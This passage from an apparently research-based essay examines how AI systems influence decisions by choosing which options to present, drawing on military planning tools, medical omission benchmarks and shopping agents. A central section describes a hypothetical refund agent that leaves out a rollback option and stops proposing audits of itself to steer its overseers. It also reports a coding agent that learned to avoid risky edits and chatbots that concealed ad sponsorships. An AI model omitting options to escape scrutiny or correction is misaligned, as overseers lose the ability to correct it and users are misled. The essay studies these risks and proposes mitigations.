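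Players did best when *ε* was between about 0.08 and 0.12. Measured roughly by the number of tiles that catch fire, they did 29.65 percent better than people playing without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone. If an unaided player would lose 50 tiles, a player with the system would lose about 35 and the AI alone about 36. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the AI's ranking. The player's judgement saved less than one more tile in this example, but it did help, even though the AI was much better at the game than the players.

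The system faded the tiles that players couldn't choose but left them on the screen, so players could see which options were unavailable. The financial adviser, by contrast, didn't mention repayment, even though it was available. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people do when they don't know that a list leaves something out.

The researchers had also trained the AI to pursue the players' own goal of saving as many tiles as possible. An AI trained to protect the most valuable timber might have removed the tiles that players most needed.

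Choosing *ε* by the players' results gives some protection against a bad ranking. If the AI's scores were useless, players would do best with a free choice, and the search would move towards an *ε* of 1. For this reason, Straitouri and colleagues expect people using the system to do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI alone. But the method needs an agreed way to score results and hundreds of similar decisions. The researchers ran about 400 games for each value of *ε*, and a client's decision about how to invest $50,000 can't be repeated that many times to compare the results.

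Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. They also say that, because the method maximises the average result, it would need to account for safety and fairness before anyone used it in high-stakes settings.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI that produces more options than people can. In the second of three 2025 trials, known as DASH, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose weapons for given targets. The tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without them, according to Henley's official Air Force article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

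Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports another comparison, from a general involved in the trials. Human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and it would take expertise to spot the subtle mistakes in them, such as not allowing for the kind of sensor the weather required. Henley describes the software's accuracy as similar to that of people, and adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

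In the third trial, planners from the United States, Canada and Britain faced a wider range of problems, such as finding somewhere to land aircraft whose home base was damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's plans. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the AI tools took less than a minute.

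The conditions of the trial favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their usual training. People and AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read it. Ohlund also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

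The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, whereas the 48 percent figure is for typical human planners. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best team, or an average tool with an average team.

### Viability is not coverage

The third trial measured viability, which does not indicate coverage (the share of the good options that are on the menu). The table compares three sets of plans for a hypothetical case in which the aircraft from the damaged base could safely land at five other airfields. For coverage, all plans that use the same airfield count as one option.

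| Who made the plans | Plans | Plans that would work | Airfields they use | Viability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool A | 100 | 97 | 1 of 5 | 97% | 20% |
| AI tool B | 100 | 97 | 5 of 5 | 97% | 100% |
| Human team | 6 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 50% | 60% |

Tool A has found 97 plans for reaching one airfield, with different routes and refuelling stops. If a missile closes that airfield, all 97 fail, while the human team still has at least two plans that work. Tool B is better than the human team on both measures. An evaluator who checks only whether each plan would work gives tools A and B the same score.

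Ohlund told Henley that AI tools explore many courses of action and so keep options open as a situation develops. That could be true, but neither the number of plans nor their viability is evidence that they cover the range of possible options. No commander can read 300 plans for one problem, so a person or program has to pick out a few, and the commander chooses from those.

### Military planning tools in 2026

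The best-known American system of this kind is Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and displays it on a map. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. The Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

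CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a Maven user selects a target that an AI has detected and compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, given constraints such as the time each would need. Every option is a way of striking the target. If the user should keep watching the target instead, she has to think of that herself, as the client had to think of her mortgage while comparing three products. Such systems can also offer other kinds of advice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of software that flags an adversary's unusual behaviour and suggests ways to deter it.

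In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously search intelligence and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* stresses that the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Like the adviser's client, commanders make the final decision, but this assurance doesn't cover who chooses the options they see.

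Faster planning also leaves less time to look for errors. Defense One (2026) argues that an accidental strike on a girls' school in Iran shows that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The error in this case was an option that shouldn't have been on the list, but staff who don't have time to check the listed options are unlikely to have time to look for missing ones.

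Supervising the software that writes the lists may be even harder. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a Pentagon security official who does not work on Agent Network called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and said governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### What medical AI leaves out

We can measure how well an AI covers the good options if someone lists those options first. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM* for 100 medical cases, based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. They listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across the 100 cases, and three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. An AI makes an error of omission if it fails to recommend an action rated 7 or higher,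 and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower.

For a simple urinary infection, for example, leaving out the standard antibiotic would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids for the pain would be one of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four medical search tools. Following an AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

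The researchers also calculated precision, the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. Both measures gave more weight to more serious errors. Precision is close to viability, and recall is close to coverage. Nearly every system had worse recall than precision. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

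The omission figures may be somewhat too high. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the AI had implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question.

But the benchmark could also miss omissions. Wu and colleagues asked eight language models to suggest possible actions, and doctors reviewed the suggestions. Specialists had checked the recommended treatment for each case and often added to it, but an appropriate action that neither the specialists nor the models suggested would not count as missing.

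In a second experiment, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for six cases each. They did better when they could consult OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than when they could use only conventional resources. But they often left out the AI's good suggestions. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than the ones they actually wrote and higher than the AI's. The doctors may have overlooked the suggestions or decided against them. Either way, offering a more complete set of options doesn't help a patient if the doctor leaves out the one the patient needs.

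Models also differ in what they leave out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers from 0 to 4. In one of its scenarios on harm reduction, which means making a risky practice safer, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five answers, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2's training may have made it too cautious about the subject. If so, the omission came from neither self-interest nor ignorance, and the patient would have got a better answer from a different model.

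### Shopping assistants

A shopping assistant may search thousands of products and show a customer three, or buy one without showing her any. Which products she misses depends partly on the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested different models on the same selection of goods and found that products' market shares varied widely between models. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI shoppers, reports that updating a model can also shift those shares substantially. A seller could therefore lose many customers overnight even though neither its product nor the customers' tastes had changed.

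When an assistant doesn't recommend a product, the customer can't tell whether the assistant ranked it lower or never considered it. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines this problem mathematically. In its model, an AI may ignore some options on the menu or add others that aren't there, and it then recommends the option it ranks highest among those it considers.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to choose between two laptops, A and B, and it recommends A. She then asks it to choose from the whole shop, and it recommends C. Kops and Tsakas assume that if an AI considers an option on a list, it also considers that option when more are added to the list. If so, the assistant considered A both times and must rank C above A. But the customer can't tell how it ranks B, because it may have ranked B below A or never considered it. Even if every recommendation matches what she would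 have chosen herself, the assistant's preferences may differ from hers, and the difference may show only when the shop's stock changes.

The assumption may fail in practice. An assistant that reads only the first page of search results could consider laptop A on a list of two and miss it on a list of 500. The customer would then be wrong to conclude that the assistant preferred C.

### Whether AI agents make choices more alike

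If millions of people consult the same few models, they may all miss the same options. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* cites early evidence that AI agents' purchases are more uniform than people's and that agents can concentrate demand on a few typical products. This is consistent with the finding that market shares differ between models, since customers of one assistant may nearly all end up with one brand of kettle, and customers of another with a different brand.

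In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents' choices with people's own in two studies. The first used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. For each person, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages the person already followed. A "generic" agent had no information about the person, while a "personalised" one had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared both agents with a random pick from each pair.

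Both agents favoured popular pages. If someone followed both the rapper Eminem and the singer Edith Piaf, the agents would usually choose Eminem, who had 12,353 followers in the data to Piaf's 69. The generic agent made people's choices less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent by 0.08. But the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

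In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts, and GPT-5-mini chose the same number for them. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but the personalised agent's were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive. The catalogues deliberately included obscure titles, which people may have skipped because they didn't recognise them.

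AI agents therefore need not all choose alike, but a distinctive choice may not suit the person. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their personalised agents, unless the agent had seen what they chose from the same catalogue. The personalised agent's choices also resembled one another slightly more than people's own did (by 0.18 standard deviations), though the range of topics was no narrower. An agent that learns from the past will tend to leave out whatever the person has never tried. If the adviser's client had spent years asking an assistant about funds, the assistant might show her more funds.

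Some people saw the catalogues in a random order and others in an order set by ChatGPT, but everyone could see all 150 items. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. An AI that sorts a full list may therefore affect people's choices much less than one that chooses for them.

When many agents do agree, their agreement may not last. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a simulated freight market in which AI agents choose carriers, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to their choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules, not on which models they used. For example, if every agent picks the same carrier and its trucks fill up, later customers have to go elsewhere. Advice has no such feedback, so an assistant can recommend the same certificate of deposit to a million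 people without making it look worse to those who ask later.

A second opinion is also less useful when assistants all leave out the same options. If human advisers forget different things, a client who visits two of them has a fair chance of hearing about her mortgage from one, but two assistants built on the same model may both leave it out. The same paper cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can be worse off overall even if it is better than what each used before, because they all make the same mistakes.

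Models from different companies seem to share only some of their mistakes. Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's medical advice. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work.

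## Whether an AI could steer its overseers through the options it offers

Most of the omissions in the last section had innocent causes, such as gaps in what a model knew or a preference for popular things. Some researchers worry that an AI might also leave out an option because the omission helps bring about a result that its training favours. This would matter most when the people choosing are the AI's *overseers*, who approve its plans, correct its mistakes and can switch it off.

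Suppose a company trains an AI agent to settle as many refund claims as possible. After an update, the agent starts to approve some fraudulent claims, and its overseers ask it what to do. It suggests a stricter rule for new customers, staff checks on large refunds, or further training on recent fraud. All three would help, and the overseers choose staff checks. The agent didn't mention the option they would have preferred, which was to go back to the version from before the update. That version settled fewer claims but didn't make this mistake.

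The agent may have missed the option, or it could have left it out to steer its overseers. To steer them this way, the agent must write the list, its training must favour a result that depends on what they choose, and it must be able to predict their choice. The overseers must also be unlikely to think of the missing option themselves. The agent can then get the result by choosing which options to list. A rule against false statements doesn't prevent this, because every line of the list is true.

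### Aims that depend on what people choose

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an advanced AI with any aim involving its programmers or users has, by default, a reason to influence them. An AI that aims to improve itself does better if its programmers don't interfere. Even an AI that follows instructions can expect to succeed more often if people give it easier ones.

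In *User maximization*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky argues that if designers tell an AI to maximise a quantity that depends partly on the user's behaviour, they have told it to "optimize the user". His example is an AI that maximises the probability of carrying out its user's instructions.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 percent of hard tasks and 95 percent of easy ones. When it lists both kinds, its user picks a hard task 70 percent of the time, and the agent succeeds at 70.5 percent of the tasks picked. Leaving most of the hard tasks off the list lowers the share of hard picks to 10 percent and raises the agent's success rate to 91.5 percent. An agent that maximises its success rate would therefore leave those tasks out, even if the user needs them done.

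The incentive disappears if the formula treats the user's instruction as fixed, because the agent can then raise its score only by doing the chosen task better. But designers can't easily treat the instruction as fixed when the system draws up the options, since its list affects which instruction the user gives.

Yudkowsky argues that the incentive exists unless designers act to avert it, but he does not measure it. Its strength in a real system depends on how the developers trained that system.

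### Rewarding proposals that people accept

Training can push an AI to leave options out even if nobody intends this and the AI has no plan to influence anyone. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a system that suggests edits to programmers in the code editor Cursor. The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more reward on average.

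In their simplified account, the system gets 0.75 points when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing when it shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The system therefore does best by withholding any suggestion with less than a 25 percent chance of acceptance.

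This makes sense for small edits, because a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers did the same amount of work as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01), so they lost few suggestions they wanted.

The same reward could do harm if the proposals differed greatly in value. Suppose the refund agent earns it for proposals to its overseers. They accept 60 percent of its proposals for small rule changes but only 20 percent of those to audit its past decisions, because audits are tedious. An accepted rule change saves the company $1,000, an accepted audit saves $50,000, and each rejected proposal costs $100 in staff time.

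| Proposal | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward to the agent | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rule change | 60% | 0.35 | $560 |
| Audit of the agent's decisions | 20% | −0.05 | $9,920 |

Training would teach the agent to stop proposing audits, although they are worth almost 18 times as much to the company as rule changes. The agent would then face less scrutiny, even if it never represented scrutiny as something to avoid. The mistake could also last. Once the agent stops proposing audits, its overseers can't correct the training by accepting one, unless the agent still occasionally proposes one at random.

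*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a related problem that Cursor's developers found in Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. It would have ended up making far fewer edits if the developers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

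Composer shows that training on users' responses can change what an agent offers in a way its developers didn't want, and that developers can catch the change when it affects a number they watch. They would be less likely to notice if the agent kept making proposals at the usual rate but stopped making one valuable kind.

### Prediction and control of the list

An AI could steer its overseers by leaving out the options they would prefer to the one that serves its aim. Like the financial adviser, it would only need to identify those options, which doesn't require a detailed picture of how its overseers think. Leaving them out is easy when the list is short.

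The prediction can also be implicit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that Cursor's editing system has learned to estimate whether programmers will accept a suggestion, although nobody trained it separately to do so. But that system handles more than 400 million requests a day, whereas overseers might decide what to do about a faulty refund agent twice a year. An AI offering them options would have little to learn from. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people choose, and the personalised agents that Matz and colleagues tested often failed to reflect people's unusual tastes.

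An AI's control over the list of options varies. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this control "selection power". It covers which options the AI generates, which it presents and how it describes them. They call it "selection by exclusion" when a system leaves out a valid option because that option would make the system's preferred outcome less likely.

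They also warn of "cosmetic alignment", in which everything the system presents passes every check, but its selection of options still leads to outcomes the people in charge didn't intend. Such a list could have perfect viability and poor coverage, as the refund agent's did. The term isn't evidence of how often AI systems produce such lists.

Overseers can think of a missing option more easily than most choosers, because they know the system and have a reason to be suspicious. Almost any team would think of switching off the refund agent, so omitting that option would achieve little. Omission is more effective when thinking of the option takes specialist knowledge, and overseers will probably have less of that knowledge as they hand more of the work to AI.

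### What models leave out when they have a reason to

The most extensive evidence comes from advertising. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as assistants for a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. When a customer asked them to recommend one of two flights, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much.

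In another experiment, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight's features, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time and left out prices 21 percent of the time.

A model that favoured the sponsor less often was not necessarily more open about the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight 28 percent of the time, one of the lower rates. But when it brought up a sponsored alternative in the second experiment, it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship.

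This is good evidence that a model can mislead people without saying anything false. It is weaker evidence that models leave out *options*, since in the second experiment they left out facts and added an option. The models also don't seem to have been calculating how to make the site the most money. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated parts of the study in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of recommending the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Wu and colleagues also found that models responded less consistently to the commission than to the customer's interests.

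Other research suggests that models are not yet very good at withholding information. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents had to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. An employee had privately revealed that she didn't want to work with a certain colleague and that she was unprepared. Agents protected the first fact but disclosed the second. The researchers read the agents' reasoning in 38 cases of disclosure and found that the agents usually recognised the risk, then justified disclosing the information anyway. Because the sample included only cases of disclosure, it doesn't show how often agents keep a secret.

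Developers may deliberately make models better at influencing decisions by leaving things out. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the person they act for by choosing what to reveal to others while remaining truthful, as a good negotiator does. The training excludes cases where the law requires disclosure. It is not known whether an agent with this skill would also use it on its overseers.

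None of these experiments had an AI draw up options for its own overseers. In the advertising experiments, the motive came from the operator's instructions, and the people misled were customers. These experiments provide no evidence that a model has left an option off a list to avoid correction or keep itself running.

### Ignorance, follow-up questions and rival systems

Most omissions by today's systems, including many of the medical ones in the last section, probably happen because the system doesn't know of an option or doesn't think of it. Such omissions needn't favour any particular outcome, whereas a system that selects its list to get a result leaves out the options that could prevent it. But training on accepted proposals can also make omissions lean in one direction, even when the system has no strategy, so finding that a system isn't scheming doesn't show that its omissions are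 harmless.

Another reply is that overseers can ask to see more options. Maier and colleagues tested short requests that customers could add to their messages. A request for a neutral table of every flight, and then for the cheapest acceptable one, cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent across ten open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero across two OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1 percent in the open-weight models.

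Having the customer ask for a table worked better than anything Maier and colleagues tried from the company's side. GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight 26 percent of the time when they changed its system instructions to favour only the customer, compared with zero percent when the customer asked for a table.

Overseers would find it harder to get the same protection. The customers' request worked only for people who knew to make it. The model already had both flights, and the customer could name a simple standard, the lowest price. Overseers can ask the refund agent to list every possible remedy, but no complete list exists, and the overseers may not be able to say in advance what makes one remedy best. The request still helps if the agent has left out an option that it would name when asked.

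A rival system might supply options the first one left out. This works best if the rival has the same information but different incentives. If both systems earn reward for accepted proposals, both will learn not to suggest the audit, and their agreement will make the list look more complete than it is. If the rival was never given the refund agent's records, it may lack the evidence that the earlier version made fewer mistakes.

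The most fundamental objection is that even a well-aligned adviser has to select which options to offer. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz accept this, and argue that such an agent still has substantial power over the outcome. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, go further, arguing that AI systems that do what people intend can gradually remove choices from consideration. In their simulations, AI systems that were truthful and never coerced anyone could still amplify small random biases in what people did. Systems that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even when other influences were ten to a hundred times as strong.

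The simulations are simple, so they illustrate a possible mechanism rather than predict what will happen to real people. Still, the objection shows that selection alone can't be the problem. An adviser is doing its job when it leaves out remedies because they wouldn't work, but it is steering if it leaves out remedies because its overseers would choose them. To forbid only steering, developers need to tell an AI how it differs from ordinary selection.

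### Whether developers can specify the rule

Recent work on AI defines manipulation in several ways, and whether the refund agent counts as manipulative depends on the definition, as it did for the financial adviser under older theories. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The agent may not meet this definition, because the overseers reasoned well about the three remedies it offered, and if training led it to drop the fourth, it may not have done so deliberately.

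Under the definition in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), manipulation involves covertly optimising for an objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. This fits an agent with a secret goal, but it fits the refund agent less well, because the company chose the goal of settling claims and the agent's overseers presumably know about it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. Failing to think of unlisted options could be such a vulnerability, but then almost any short list might count as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes another definition to experts: influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". This definition has the same problem, because no usable list gives people a full understanding of what they could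 do.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that better wording would help. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so it is very hard to distinguish good ways of changing them, such as giving counsel, from bad ones. He thinks people usually draw the line by asking whose free will an action came from. That idea would be of little use to an AI that could predict exactly how each possible list of options would affect its overseers, because it would see their choices as the result of ordinary causes.

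Byrnes considers several replacements, and three of them bear directly on menus:

- Developers could penalise an AI for changing what people want, compared with what they would want if it did nothing. But true information changes what people want too. An agent that told its overseers about the earlier version would be penalised for the most useful thing it could say.
- They could compare people's choices with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection under good conditions. For a menu, this resembles asking which option the overseers would rank highest if they weighed every feasible one. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.
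- They could build an AI that gives people relevant information but is indifferent to what they decide. Byrnes objects that an AI can't explain something new and difficult well without caring whether people end up understanding it, and that what people believe affects what they want.

The last idea may work better for menus than for explanations in general. An agent could aim for its overseers to understand each remedy without aiming for a particular choice. But it would still need a standard for picking three remedies out of hundreds, and any useful standard depends on what the overseers want.

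Byrnes calls his conclusion a current guess, and he is mainly concerned with a possible future kind of AI modelled on the brain, not with language models. A commenter on his essay argues that a natural definition of non-manipulation may exist after all. On this argument, a mind that solves problems by dividing them into parts must stop the process working on one part from taking over the others, so any capable AI would need some form of non-manipulation internally. The commenter admits that this doesn't supply the definition.

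A narrower rule that avoids the word "manipulation" might be enough. Developers could require that whether the AI lists an option not depend on how listing it would affect the AI's own reward. This would forbid the refund agent from leaving out the audit on the grounds that overseers usually reject it, but would let the agent leave out a remedy that wouldn't work. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a system trained on accepted proposals may not contain a separate record of why it left something out. It also wouldn't cover options the AI left out because it didn't know about them.

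### The dispute over keeping people in charge

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. She noted that he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

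Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he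 does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report.

Amodei, Wang and Altman have all publicly favoured keeping people in charge, but it is less clear what that means when an AI draws up the options. Suppose a minister asks an AI for three ways to deal with rising electricity prices, and picks one. The AI completes the task of writing the proposals from start to finish, so by Amodei's distinction it isn't governing. Yet by choosing which options to include, it may have settled most of the question before the minister saw them, even though she kept the final decision.

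Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this can happen even when people have plenty of options. An AI may help define the problem itself, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, and so make some futures look realistic while people stop considering others. If the minister's AI assumes that high prices are caused only by a shortage of power stations, it could offer her thirty proposals for building them and none for using less electricity.

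How much control she loses depends on the same conditions as in the refund case. An AI with no stake in her decision may leave out a good proposal by accident, but has no reason to leave out the one she would choose. Her civil servants, the opposition and the newspapers can also suggest alternatives if they understand the electricity system well enough. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The minister could then still reject all three proposals, but nobody around her could suggest a fourth.

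## How to test a menu for missing options and reduce the harm

The minister can't tell from three proposals what a fourth would have been, and neither can the adviser's client. But there are ways to find missing options, or at least to estimate how many there are. Each works against only some omissions.

### Listing your own options first

Reading the menu first can make it harder to think of other options. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes how this could happen with a language model. The model tends to offer typical ideas, and reading them can keep a person from thinking of others they would have remembered. If the client had written down her own options before the meeting, the three brochures could not have made her forget the mortgage.

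The evidence on whether AI narrows people's ideas is mixed. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) cites two experiments on design work. In one, from 2024, people who used AI-generated images had fewer and less varied ideas. In the other, from 2025, generative AI reduced people's fixation on particular ideas. Someone who lists her own options first can still use AI afterwards.

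A bigger problem is that people's own lists are short. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they listed.

People also forget some of their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students what had mattered, or would matter, in choosing a business school. The students wrote their own lists, then ticked everything relevant on a master list of 28 objectives and marked which of these they had already written down. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them. Of these students, 71 percent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10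 percent had missed the most important one. The master list may have made some objectives seem more important than they had been, but these students had all faced the decision in real life.

Someone who forgets an objective is unlikely to look for options that serve it. In their other four studies, Siebert and Keeney found that using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of the options people thought of. The client could write down "keep the money safe", "earn some interest" and "have less to pay each month", then look for ways to achieve each one. The last objective is likely to remind her of the mortgage. The method helps less with options she has never heard of, which may have included bond funds.

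### Showing the fallback

A menu should describe what happens if the chooser picks nothing in as much detail as it describes the options. The adviser's sheet could have included the line "Leave the money where it is: no interest, available at any time," which would have made it harder to sell the client anything worse than doing nothing. The evidence that this helps is indirect. If Oregon's ballots had stated how much state aid the schools would still receive after a no vote, voters might not have overlooked it.

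A menu that shows the fallback can still leave out other options. The 2016 Brexit referendum included its fallback, staying in the European Union, but Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) note in *Generative Social Choice* that voters could not choose anything between staying and a clean break, even if more of them would have supported a compromise. Politicians could still negotiate a compromise afterwards, because the ballot said only "leave".

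### Write-ins that other people see

When a survey respondent types an answer into an "other" box, only the researcher sees it. The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy designed *wiki surveys*, in which later respondents also see the ideas that earlier ones add. *Bit by Bit* explains that each respondent picks the better of two ideas, repeats this as many times as they like, and can add an idea at any point.

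New York's mayor's office used a wiki survey in 2010 and 2011 to consult residents on the city's sustainability plan. The office supplied 25 ideas to start. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents made 31,893 choices between pairs of ideas and added 464 new ones. Salganik and Levy (2015) scored each idea by its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, and 8 of the 10 best-scoring ideas came from respondents. If those ten were the good options, the official list covered 20 percent of them. In a similar OECD survey on education, 7 of the top 10 ideas came from respondents, although the organisers had started with 60.

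Residents' ideas scored lower on average than the office's, but there were far more of them and their scores varied more, so they included most of the best ideas and some of the worst. The office approved 244 of them, 91 percent of the final pool of 269. If the two groups of ideas had been equally good, residents would have taken about nine of the top ten places. The survey is therefore evidence that even a competent list of 25 can miss most of the best options, not that officials have worse ideas than the public.

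Some of the successful additions were new to the office's list, such as plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they don't run their engines in port. This idea involved both freight and energy, which different staff handled. Other additions reworded a familiar aim. For example, the top idea was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking near its source, where the office would have written "protect the watershed".

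An "other" box alone would have lost much of this. Nobody else would have voted on the additions, and a limit of one per person would have excluded nearly half of them. The "nearly half" is uncertain because the office had uploaded some ideas in batches after public meetings.

The organizer of a wiki survey still decides which submitted ideas appear. The mayor's office rejected 220 ideas as inappropriate or duplicates, and an office could use the same grounds to reject an idea it disliked. The respondents were not a random sample of New Yorkers, so the scores reflect only the preferences of those who took part.

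The method needs many people to answer the same question in turn, and the adviser's client is only one person. But the adviser's firm could show later clients the options that earlier clients wrote in. The developer of a programming agent could likewise show users the answers that earlier users typed under "Other".

### Options that a language model writes for a group

A wiki survey can include only ideas that someone has written down. *Generative social choice* uses a language model to write new ones. Fish and colleagues use this method to reduce a large set of opinions to a short slate of statements meant to represent everyone fairly.

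The model uses people's survey answers to predict how highly each person would rate any statement, and it writes statements that a group of a given size would rate highly. With 100 people and five places on the slate, the method first looks for the statement whose lowest rating within some group of 20 people is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, removes those 20 people, and repeats the search with the other 80.

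The result satisfies a condition called *balanced justified representation*. The method matches each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. If 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement at 5 or higher, the condition requires that at least one of them rate their own matched statement at 5 or higher.

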